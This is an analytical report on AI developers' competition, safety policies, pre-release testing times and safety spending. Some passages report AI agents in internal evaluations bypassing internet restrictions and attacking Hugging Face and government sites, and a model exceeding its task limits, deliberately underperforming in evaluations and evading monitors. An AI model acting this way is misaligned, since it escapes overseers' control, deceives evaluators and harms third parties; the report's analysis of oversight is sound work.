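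The percentages depend on the choice of µ, so only the pattern matters. Enmity between teams raises the risk and, perhaps surprisingly, so does information about their capabilities. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to make up for it. If everyone's capability is public, a leader with a narrow lead must cut safety to stay ahead. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.2, its safety level is only 0.2, because at any higher level the runner-up could gain by reducing its own safety and overtaking it.

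Extra teams usually add to the danger. The one exception is when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. More teams can then reduce the risk, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team taking chances.

### When companies can cooperate

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, ask what would make companies hold back. All three worked at OpenAI at the time. By cooperation they mean that companies keep up an acceptable level of investment in safety while still competing on everything else. A company gains by cooperating if

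p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

Here p is the probability that the rival cooperates. The company earns a if both cooperate, b if only it cooperates, c if only it rushes and d if both rush. With the payoffs of the two-company game (8, 3, 10 and 5), no value of p satisfies this condition, so the company will rush however much it trusts its rival. But if some customers wait for the fully tested product, so that a company rushing alone earns only 7, the condition becomes p > 2/3, and a company that is confident enough in its rival will test.

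Companies can become more willing to cooperate if they trust each other more or if the payoffs change. Caution is easier when companies gain more from all being careful, lose less from being the only careful one, gain less from being the only careless one, or would suffer more if they all rushed.

Drug companies also profit from reaching the market early, but Askell and colleagues argue that regulation, liability and customers discourage them from skimping on safety by making unsafe drugs expensive for the seller. They expected these pressures to be weaker for AI, because buyers and regulators can't easily judge a model's safety and much of the harm falls on third parties.

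Industries sometimes regulate themselves, with mixed results. Askell and colleagues contrast the American nuclear industry's inspection body with a chemical industry programme that most observers consider less successful. The nuclear body has an agreement with a government regulator that can impose sanctions, which may explain the difference.

### What companies have written about their rivals

In 2018 OpenAI promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence first, and to help it instead. Under the April 2025 version of its safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for a type of risk if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a model with dangerous capabilities of that type and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must acknowledge the change publicly, judge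 that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "more protective" than the other developer's.

The clause drew criticism at the time, as Fortune (2025) reported. The condition about staying more protective prevents the worst kind of spiral, in which two companies that both follow the rule keep undercutting each other. But it still lets companies weaken their safeguards in response to the least careful one. If OpenAI's safeguards were at 8 out of 10 and a rival released a similar model with safeguards at 3, OpenAI could go as low as 4. The condition about overall risk also becomes easier to meet as the world gets more dangerous, because a second careless model adds less risk than the first. In August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

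Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes a public promise not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless the company had adequate safeguards. Many readers took this as a promise to pause if necessary. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, drops that language, citing a collective action problem. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research.

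The old promise was weaker than it looked. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund trace an escape clause back to the first version of the policy, from 2023. That clause covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards.

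In 2026, Anthropic mainly changed which future safeguards it promises by default. It had previously promised strong ones but allowed itself to relax them if rivals did not match them. It now promises more modest ones and will strengthen them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. For example, protection against the theft of a model by a hostile state has become a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic did not weaken the safeguards it already had. It also promised regular public reports on its models' risks and a list of non-binding safety goals.

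An appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026), the latest version found, sets out what the company will do in three situations.

- If Anthropic is clearly ahead with a highly capable model, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead.
- If all competitors with such models have strong safeguards, it will match or exceed them, and delay if it must.
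- If one competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

These commitments fit the theory closely. A company with a long lead has room to be cautious, and a company whose rivals are careful has less reason to rush. But the appendix contains no firm commitment for a close race against careless rivals, the situation the models predict is most dangerous. In April, Anthropic added to the policy that it would "strongly consider pausing" in other situations too. It describes this addition as mostly a clarification, and considering a pause is much weaker than promising one.

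The first two commitments also apply only to models that could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams. They depend on evidence about rivals' progress and safeguards, which Anthropic may not have. Armstrong and colleagues' warning about information concerns capabilities, so it isn't a reason to hide safeguards, and a company should find it easier to be careful if it knows that a rival is.

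### The call to slow down

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked the whole industry to slow down, giving two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and during internal tests OpenAI's agents had, without being told to, attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents that misbehaved as badly could take over much of the internet.

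Amodei proposes that each frontier developer first give outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments. Finally, the United States and its allies would seek agreements with authoritarian governments. Amodei had rejected earlier calls for a pause because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He now thinks an extra year or two would be useful, since current models show many of the problems researchers need to study.

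Within days, two competitors of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei backed his call to slow AI development. Sam Altman wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", according to *Elon Musk, Sam Altman back Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's call to slow* (Gupta, 2026). Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, also supported the call, according to *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026).

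The two-company game predicts this agreement, since both companies prefer payoffs of 8 each to 5 each. But a company that intends to rush would say the same, so the statements are weak evidence that anyone will slow down. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, lists competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit and opposition from President Trump among the obstacles.

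Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and by November had begun working with embedded evaluators. OpenAI announced its own programme with four outside organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November. Evaluators inside a company could tell others whether it is cutting corners, which would make it easier for companies to trust each other. But they can't change companies' incentives unless someone acts on their findings.

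*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines legislation to bind frontier developers. It would include risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on AI that improves itself, and measures to control the overall pace of development. Amodei still considers a complete halt neither feasible nor desirable.

Amodei also argues that competition can improve safety, in what he calls a "race to the top". Anthropic asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them, and he says those companies then become much more interested in that practice. His evidence is his own recollection, but the mechanism is plausible where skilled staff are scarce. He admits that a leading company has more of this influence but also speeds up the field by being ahead.

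OpenAI proposed shared safety standards on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*. The company maintains that "competition drives progress" but also calls for limits on how far AI's abilities can exceed people's. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each agreed level of capability. The proposal does not set the exact levels, according to ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary.

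### An excuse or a real constraint?

A company that wants to release early for its own reasons can always blame a rival. Outsiders find this hard to check because the company itself judges how close and how careful its competitors are. Sceptics can point to Anthropic, which abandoned the idea of an unconditional pause because of a situation that it says "has not yet arisen". Williams and Freund report that some people lost trust in Anthropic because it had let the old commitment appear more binding than it was. They also fear that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

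On balance, though, they defend the change. They argue that the old promise, with its escape clause, would have given Anthropic a reason to play down the risk of each new model. They prefer a company that admits its limits to one that makes promises it won't keep. This is a reasonable defence of Anthropic's candour, but it does not show that pausing would have been a mistake.

A company that really feels trapped in a race should want rules that bind everyone. Williams and Freund wrote in early 2026 that Anthropic's efforts to secure regulation fell short of what its own argument implied. Amodei partly answers them in his November essay, but general support for legislation commits a company to little. A better test is whether the company backs a specific bill that would slow it down.

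Some also suspect that a slowdown suits the companies already in front. Limits on progress could preserve their lead, and talks about safety could turn into an agreement not to compete. Askell and colleagues point out that a price war is also a collective action problem for companies, but customers benefit from it. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for a law or an exemption from competition rules to address safety.

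Other critics object that pausing alone would only hand the lead to less careful rivals. Some invented numbers show when they would be right. Suppose only the first powerful system matters. If a careful company rushes, it has a 50% chance of being first and its system has a 10% chance of causing a disaster. Its rival's system has a 20% chance. The overall risk is then 15%. Full testing cuts the careful company's own risk to 2% but also makes it less likely to be first. If its chance of being first falls to q, the overall risk is

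2% × q + 20% × (1 − q)

This is below 15% only if q is above about 28%. Delay might therefore make the world safer if it is short and more dangerous if it is long.

The result changes if every release carries its own risk. The rival's model comes out whether or not the careful company waits, so delaying to test reduces the total danger. The argument against one company pausing on its own is therefore strongest for a system powerful enough to give its owner a lasting advantage, and weak for an ordinary chatbot update. It also leaves out the possibility that others would follow. Williams and Freund think a pause by Anthropic would have been a credible warning and might have prompted wider action.

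There is little practical experience to show how much a company loses by waiting. In 2026, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, and said the decision put it at a competitive disadvantage. The pause ran from 20 September to 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). A pause of less than two weeks can't show what a company would lose by pausing for six months.

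### How well the models fit this market

Armstrong and colleagues assume a race with a single finish line, which does not describe the chatbot market. Companies release one model after another, and customers can switch, as ChatGPT's loss of share in the first half of 2026 suggests. A lead that can shrink so quickly is worth less than a permanent one, but the threat of losing users also gives a company a reason to hurry. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that AI development may be an endless race, and note that followers sometimes do better than pioneers because they can learn from the first company's work. Repeated competition should also make cooperation easier if companies can see what their rivals are doing.

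The assumption that teams know each other's capabilities fits better. Benchmarks and leaderboards show how close the leading public AI models are, although companies can hide what they haven't released. The theory also assumes that safety work slows a team down. This is true of a test that takes a month, but some safety work makes a product more useful, and skipping it can backfire. OpenAI had to withdraw its April 2025 update within days. We can't tell from the theory how much testing companies have actually cut.

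Armstrong and colleagues' model assumes that a disaster is equally bad for every team, so even a selfish team has a strong reason to avoid one. That assumption fits only the most extreme risks. When a chatbot gives someone dangerous advice, most of the harm falls on that person and little on the company. The model may therefore understate the temptation to rush when the risk is an everyday failure.

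AI development would become more like a race with a single finish line if AI began to do most of the work of building its successors. A company a few months ahead could then use its model to extend its lead, leaving rivals no later chance to catch up or retaliate. Askell and colleagues warned in 2019 that very rapid progress would make the race more like a game that companies play only once, which would give them less reason to cooperate. Amodei is asking competitors to hold back, but they may find that harder if he is right that AI has begun to speed up its own development.

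## Has testing before release been cut short?

Companies racing to release models could save time by testing less. To find out whether they have, we need to know who tested each model, for how long, on which version, and when the results came out. Developers publish some of this in the system cards, or model cards, that accompany their models, and journalists and outside testers have added more. The testers mentioned most often are the research organisations METR and Apollo Research; SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks; and UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute.

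### From six months to a few days

People usually compare later models with GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 after six months of testing. OpenAI said it spent those months making the model safer, so that period included fixes as well as tests.

The *Washington Post* reported that OpenAI squeezed its catastrophic-risk tests of GPT-4o, released in May 2024, into a single week and had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began. OpenAI's account, in OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, describes more than 100 outside testers who spoke 45 languages between them and tried various versions over several months. Both accounts could be true, because outsiders can look for bad behaviour in early versions while an internal team leaves its formal tests until the end. But a company that finds a serious problem in the last week has little time to fix it without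 delaying the launch. OpenAI published GPT-4o's system card in August, three months after the first release.

The best-known evidence of shorter testing is a *Financial Times* report from April 2025. Eight people familiar with the work said OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups "just days" to assess its models, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). They said the tests had also become less thorough and had fewer resources. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes one current tester as saying, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less". The sources were anonymous, and each may have seen only part of the process. However, in its reported replies, OpenAI defended its faster methods and did not dispute the shorter schedule.

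METR supported part of this account on the record when OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini later that month. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR had tested the models "in a relatively short time" and only with simple *scaffolds*, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps. METR expected more effort to produce higher scores. Hurried testing can therefore make a model look less capable, and so less dangerous, than it is.

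Documentation was also late or missing in spring 2025. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March, calling it experimental, and published a model card about three weeks later. EA Crux Project's *Lab Behavior & Industry* notes that OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1. OpenAI said the model was not a frontier one. When a report is late, people start using the model before outsiders can check the case for releasing it. The tests themselves may still have been done on time, since a company can have the results before it writes them up.

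### Testing times after o3

In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the blogger miclchen collected dates from system cards and evaluators' reports. The table shows four of them. A checkpoint is a version of a model saved during its development.

| Model | Tester | Time | Version tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | METR | Most of the work took one week | – |
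| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | UK AISI | Access began seven days before launch | Early snapshot |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | Two weeks | Checkpoints, the first on 4 November |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | Eight days | Two pre-release checkpoints |

Each figure covers one outside tester, so we can't infer from SecureBio's eight days how long OpenAI's own staff or other outsiders had to test GPT-5.5. We also can't compare the figures directly with GPT-4's six months, which covered the whole effort. Across the industry, outside testers' access before release has ranged from none to more than 20 working days.

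UK AISI also tested GPT-5.5, and its experience suggests that the version testers receive matters at least as much as the time they get. OpenAI changed the model's protections against misuse in cyberattacks to address a problem, and OpenAI's own testing campaigns found that the final configuration blocked every verified serious *jailbreak*, a trick that gets a model to break its rules. But UK AISI could not properly test that configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). Even with an extra week on the earlier version, UK AISI could not have learned whether the change worked.

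Outside testers of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in early September 2026, included UK AISI and Apollo Research. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that UK AISI found that, in a minority of cases, the model went beyond its task even when the instructions made the limits explicit, for example by carrying out simulated attacks on software that other programs depend on. OpenAI's safety overview reports that Astra withstood jailbreaks much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, including in longer exchanges. The outside testers evidently had enough access to find and report unwelcome results, but these findings don't show how many days they had.

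### Can faster tests be as good?

OpenAI responded to the *Financial Times* report by pointing to automation. It also said the checkpoints it tested were nearly identical to the final models, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. Johannes Heidecke, who led safety systems at OpenAI, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI's April 2025 safety framework combines automated tests with in-depth reviews.

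Automation has a real advantage when a failure is rare. If a model fails in a proportion p of conversations, the chance of seeing at least one failure in n tests is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a fault appears once in 10,000 conversations, a team that reads 1,000 conversations has about a 10% chance of seeing it, while software that runs 30,000 has a 95% chance. The software might finish overnight and the team might need weeks, so a shorter test can be the better one, as long as the software covers the right situations and can recognise the fault.

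Automated tests mostly look for problems that someone has already thought of. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described a model built to work on hard problems for long periods. The company gave a limited number of staff access, and they encountered new kinds of failure that its pre-release evaluations had missed. Running those evaluations more often would probably not have helped. OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from what it had learned.

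Some tests are also hard to speed up. To estimate the worst a model could do, testers can *fine-tune* a copy, training it further on specialised material such as virology. This takes custom data, computing power and experts. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had done it only with older, less capable models, despite an earlier commitment to such tests. The safety report for o3-mini, for example, gave a fine-tuning result for GPT-4o and none for newer models. OpenAI replied that no standard requires fine-tuning and that it documents its methods openly. This is stronger evidence of a cut than a shorter testing period, because running other tests faster can't make up for one the company didn't run.

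OpenAI did use this kind of fine-tuning to test gpt-oss, the models it released for download in August 2025. The test was especially relevant because anyone who downloads a model can fine-tune it. OpenAI asked outside experts to review the method over several weeks and changed the process in response, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025).

Developers can also save time by reusing results for similar models. For example, OpenAI did not repeat its safety evaluations for the "pro" setting of GPT-5, which runs the same model with more computation, because it considered the existing results a good guide. Suppose a company once released one model a year after 26 weeks of testing and now releases eight, with three weeks of testing each. Each model gets far less time, but the company still spends 24 weeks a year on testing, and the shorter tests may miss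 little if most results carry over from one model to the next.

Companies can't easily know in advance when earlier test results will carry over to an updated model. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 was a modest change to a familiar model, and OpenAI had no launch test for the sycophancy it introduced. Reusing results is safest when a company first checks what has changed, which takes some time.

### What would settle the question?

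A good record of testing would list the access each tester had, because two days with the right access can be more useful than a month with the wrong version. It would also list the risks each tester covered, the date of each result, and the date of the decision to launch.

To find out whether a model could help make a weapon, testers need a version without the usual refusals, but to find out whether the public can get that help, they need the final product with all its safeguards. OpenAI gave some outside testers versions of GPT-5 with fewer safeguards, and let others read the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before an answer. Reading it can reveal whether a model is deliberately doing badly on a test. Developers have a legitimate reason to limit such access, since details of a model's design could help competitors or attackers.

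Testers also need to be able to publish what they find. OpenAI reviews their publications for confidentiality and accuracy before approving them, and the contract excerpts it released treat the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. It pays many of its testers, though it says that payment never depends on the results. None of this proves that OpenAI has suppressed an unfavourable report, and it has allowed several testers to publish their own reports, but readers can't tell what a report contained before OpenAI reviewed it.

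It is hardest to establish whether a bad test result can still stop a launch. If UK AISI had needed five days to find a serious fault in Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic would have had two days left to fix it or postpone the release. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs, but the company's leadership can reject its advice. A board committee oversees these decisions. The people responsible for growth can therefore overrule the people responsible for testing, so it matters how often they have done so.

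Extra testing time may also achieve less as models get better at recognising and gaming tests. If a model is hiding its abilities, a longer test could produce more misleading results. Futurum Group reports that Astra can deliberately underperform in evaluations under adversarial conditions and evade monitors built to catch this. Its chain of thought is also shorter and less informative than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

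### A test that slowed a launch

OpenAI's Astra is the clearest recent case in which a test result affected a company's plans. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in the model (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). A model reaches this level if it can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI paused some work on Astra and slowed its development.

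OpenAI requires stronger safeguards for such a model even during development. It moved Astra's training and evaluation to more secure systems, and a significant number of these jobs were still on hold on 18 August. After further tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that the model met the threshold, and the rollout began within days.

In this case testing worked as its supporters want, since OpenAI found a dangerous ability before release and changed its plans. But only about four weeks passed between the first warning and the rollout. OpenAI may have had the safeguards nearly ready, or it may have been reluctant to wait longer. Outsiders can't calculate the delay without knowing when the company originally planned to release Astra.

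### Did the training pauses answer tests or accidents?

OpenAI also halted training twice in 2026, both times after accidents. In August, however, the company cited Astra's test results as a further reason for caution.

During an internal cybersecurity evaluation in July, OpenAI's models bypassed their internet restrictions and attacked Hugging Face. The attack came mainly from a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. A longer check before release would not have prevented the attack, because it happened during internal testing.

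OpenAI announced on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run remained on hold. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the pause began in late July. It therefore started before OpenAI announced its concern about Astra, which supports the view that the accident prompted the pause.

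The improvements OpenAI made during this pause were not enough. On 20 September, an agent in training on a search task found a gap in the system that translates web addresses and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI had prepared a *safety case*, a structured argument that the training was safe, but it "assumed that the model could not access the live internet", according to the company's incident report, quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The case also assumed, correctly, that monitoring would catch a successful attempt. The monitors noticed within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later.

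OpenAI stopped the run after two and a half hours. Under the procedure it had announced in August, staff who received a top-priority alert were expected to pause the activity unless they could confirm within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI seems to have missed that deadline, unless this alert had a lower priority. It has since built a control system that cuts off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, though staff still have to decide to give the order.

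OpenAI first stopped the affected run, then halted all training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. Public pressure may have contributed. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that lawmakers and technical experts were urging AI companies to slow down, and that OpenAI had just disclosed other incidents involving government websites.

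Even so, these pauses suggest that competition doesn't always prevail. OpenAI halted for a couple of weeks even though its competitor Anthropic kept going. OpenAI said that its new security requirements had caused "great cost and delays" to its research, and it estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computation needed to run the monitored models. Anthropic argued that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary and pointed to a 186-page risk report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

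### Reviews before each stage

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out a three-stage process. In the research stage, a model trains in isolation from the internet. In the second stage, staff use it for real work, with access to the internet, internal messages and the company's code. The third stage is release to customers. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to each new stage.

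OpenAI's review before staff use addresses a weakness that the accidents exposed. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to get around security limits, and replays real sessions from its coding tool to see how the model would behave. For Astra, OpenAI had already introduced an alignment evaluation that could block internal use. Before release, outside testers also examine the most capable models, and OpenAI looks again at any warnings from staff use.

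Staff use can reveal faults that a fixed set of tests misses, as it did with the long-running model in July. Some of the testing that used to happen after launch, or in the last weeks before it, now happens earlier. A count of the days that outsiders spend with a nearly finished model doesn't include staff use or this earlier testing.

The reviews are still largely OpenAI's judgement of its own work. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning continues, but describes full safety cases of the kind used in aviation or nuclear power as an aspiration. In November, OpenAI admitted embedded evaluators from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They could check whether the reviews affect the company's decisions, most usefully by reporting how often a review has delayed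 or stopped a model that OpenAI wanted to move forward.

### Is there a trend?

OpenAI probably shortened its testing between GPT-4 in 2023 and o3 in April 2025. Eight people described the change, METR complained of limited time, and OpenAI argued that it could now do more in less time. The size of the cut is uncertain. The popular comparison of six months with a few days is between the whole period of work on GPT-4 and the time some testers had with o3.

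Testing time shows no clear further decline since then, but the four outside tests in the table are too few, and their aims too different, to establish a trend. They do suggest that a week or two had become common, while the models became capable of much longer and more complicated work. If a task takes a model several days, a tester with one week can watch it only once or twice from start to finish.

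It is less clear whether testing has become worse. OpenAI monitors its models more closely during training than it did in early 2025, and now formally reviews them before staff use them. But UK AISI could not check the final safeguards on GPT-5.5, and Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. The evidence supports neither a steady decline nor a steady improvement across the industry.

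## Is testing and robustness work underfunded relative to its value?

A company could test every model for as long as it used to and still test too little, if another week would prevent more harm than it cost. The usual argument that companies do test too little has four premises:

1. Much of the harm from a faulty model falls on people outside the company that releases it.
2. Once someone has worked out how to test for a problem, rivals can use the method without having paid for it.
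3. Buyers can't see how well a company has tested, so a careful company can't easily charge more.
4. A delay costs the company money immediately and for certain, while the benefit is the absence of a failure that might never have happened.

If these premises hold, and nothing offsets them, companies will stop testing while more testing would still be worth its cost to society.

### What a month of testing is worth

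Suppose a month of testing costs a company $50 million, including the sales it loses by waiting, and cuts the chance of a $10 billion failure from 2% to 1%. The expected gain to society is

(2% − 1%) × $10 billion = $100 million

which is twice the cost. But a company that would bear only a fifth of the loss gains $20 million, so it skips the test. It would run the test only if it bore more than half of the loss.

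The same company might still do a lot of testing. Suppose the risk starts at 8% and each month of testing halves it, again at $50 million a month.

| Month | Risk of failure | Gain to society | Gain to a company that bears a fifth of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% to 4% | $400m | $80m |
| 2 | 4% to 2% | $200m | $40m |
| 3 | 2% to 1% | $100m | $20m |
| 4 | 1% to 0.5% | $50m | $10m |

The company stops testing after one month, but society would benefit from three. The argument therefore predicts that companies will do too little testing, rather than none, so a company's long list of completed tests doesn't refute it.

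How much of the loss a company bears depends on who gets hurt. When OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, they harmed a company that had no say in how OpenAI ran its evaluation. A company also bears a smaller share of the loss as disasters grow, because it can't lose more than it is worth. A company worth $500 billion that caused $10 trillion of damage would bear at most a twentieth of it, even if courts made it pay all they could.

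Companies also have too little incentive to develop tests that their rivals can use. If a new test costs $30 million to develop and saves each of five companies $10 million, the five together gain $20 million, but none of them would pay for it alone. Companies do give some methods away. In a survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), OpenAI reported that it was releasing its tests of how well people can monitor a model's reasoning. But rivals don't always use the methods available to them. OpenAI launched its April 2025 update without a sycophancy test, years after Anthropic had built one.

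Managers may also undervalue testing because they rarely see it work. In the example, skipping the third month changes the outcome one time in a hundred, so 99 of every 100 managers who skip it will save $50 million and appear to have made the right decision.

### What companies spend

The argument implies a shortfall but not its size, so critics often point to how little companies spend on safety compared with capability. Companies publish few of the figures needed for this comparison. Amodei writes that Anthropic has always devoted a "substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI's risks, but he doesn't give a number.

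The most useful recent figure is Anthropic's estimate, cited in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), that safety received about 6% of its research computing in one week of 2026. The estimate relied on best-effort labels, and the week may not have been typical. Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing implies that at least 73% of its computing expenditure in the first half of the year went to uses other than serving paying customers, such as research, internal use and free users. If research took all of that 73%, safety received about 4.4% of the total. Anthropic spent $5.56 billion on computing and infrastructure in the second quarter, so safety's share would have been roughly $240 million.

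That is nearly $1 billion a year for one company's computing alone. *Safety Spending at Scale*, an undated estimate on the EA Crux Project's website, puts global safety spending at $700 million to $1.25 billion a year, compared with more than $100 billion for capability. Either the global figure is out of date or the two figures cover different work.

The share of resources a company reports devoting to safety depends on what it counts as safety. That could include research into why models deceive, filters that block instructions for making weapons, and software that monitors agents during training. Monitoring takes a lot of computation, as OpenAI has found, so a company that counts it will report a much larger share than one that counts only research.

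Counts of safety staff are just as uncertain. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, estimated that about 373 people work on safety at four leading companies, or 3.4% of their workforce, including around 200 at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. The Future of Life Institute asked companies how many technical safety staff they had. Five returned the survey, but only the Chinese developer Z.ai gave a number. It reported more than ten, working on immediate product safety such as preventing jailbreaks.

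Job advertisements show where companies wanted to grow. Epoch AI found that sales and related jobs rose within a year from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's open roles, and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's. These are shares of vacancies, not staff, so safety teams may have grown too.

Publications are easier to count, but they are a poor guide to effort. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) used a language model to sort companies' research by title into safety and other work. Companies have commercial reasons to keep capability discoveries secret and publicise safety work, so such counts probably overstate safety's share of research.

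Governments also pay for some testing. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that public AI safety and security institutes have spread to more countries, but work on responsible AI is not keeping pace with deployment. Early budgets were small by the industry's standards. Britain announced £100 million in 2023 for the taskforce that became UK AISI, and the US Congress provided up to $10 million for an American institute in 2024. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic spent about £100 million on computing every two days, though a testing institute doesn't have to train or serve the models it examines.

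### OpenAI's 20% promise

In July 2023, OpenAI promised computing power for work on keeping AI much more capable than people under control. Gan describes the pledge as 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured to date, spread over four years. OpenAI could therefore have kept its promise in full while giving this work only a small share of its later computing power. For example, if a company reserves 20 of its 100 chips for safety and its total stock then doubles every year, those 20 will be 1.25% of the total after four years.

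By most accounts OpenAI did not keep this promise. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, left in May 2024 and criticised OpenAI for putting "shiny products" ahead of safety (Fortune, 2025). He also complained that the team had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI dissolved the team that month, and people familiar with its work told reporters that it had never received anything close to the promised 20%. OpenAI moved the research to other teams, so the episode is better evidence that it broke a promise than of how much it spent on safety overall.

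Outsiders would find a similar promise hard to check today. According to its filing, Anthropic plans its computing "on a total basis rather than by individual workload", and its 6% estimate covers only one week.

### Grades instead of accounts

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes an index that assesses companies' practices, not their spending. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence up to 3 June. The table shows the overall grades and those for two areas: risk assessment, which covers testing, and existential safety, which covers preparation for AI that could match or exceed human abilities.

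| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | D |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D− | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | F | F |
| xAI | F | D− | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

The grades depend heavily on what companies disclose. The institute admits that it often can't distinguish poor transparency from poor practice, and that it can't verify companies' claims. Some indicators also reward cooperation with the institute or agreement with its views, such as completing its survey or endorsing a 2025 statement against developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe.

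The index is more useful for the specific gaps it identifies. None of the nine companies had run *human uplift trials* on the flagship models examined. These trials compare how far people get on a dangerous task with and without a model's help. Almost no company had obtained a genuinely independent review of its safety evaluations. Companies could pay for both of these known methods, so testing is limited by more than a lack of ideas.

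### How much should society spend?

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, tries to calculate the right amount for the most extreme risk, that AI kills everyone. In his model, a person has an income y and divides it between consumption c and spending x on reducing the risk. The person chooses x to make

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV

as large as possible. Here u(c) is the benefit of consuming now, δ(x) is the probability of extinction after spending x, V is the value of future life, and β discounts the future. More spending lowers δ but leaves less to consume.

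American government agencies value a life at about $10 million, so removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per person ($85,000). Jones assumes in his baseline that a 1% risk arrives after ten years, that spending can remove at most half of it, and that spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. He puts the best level of spending at 15.8% of GDP a year for the whole decade, giving no weight to future generations.

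| Assumption changed | Best spending, share of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 15.8% |
| Risk is 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
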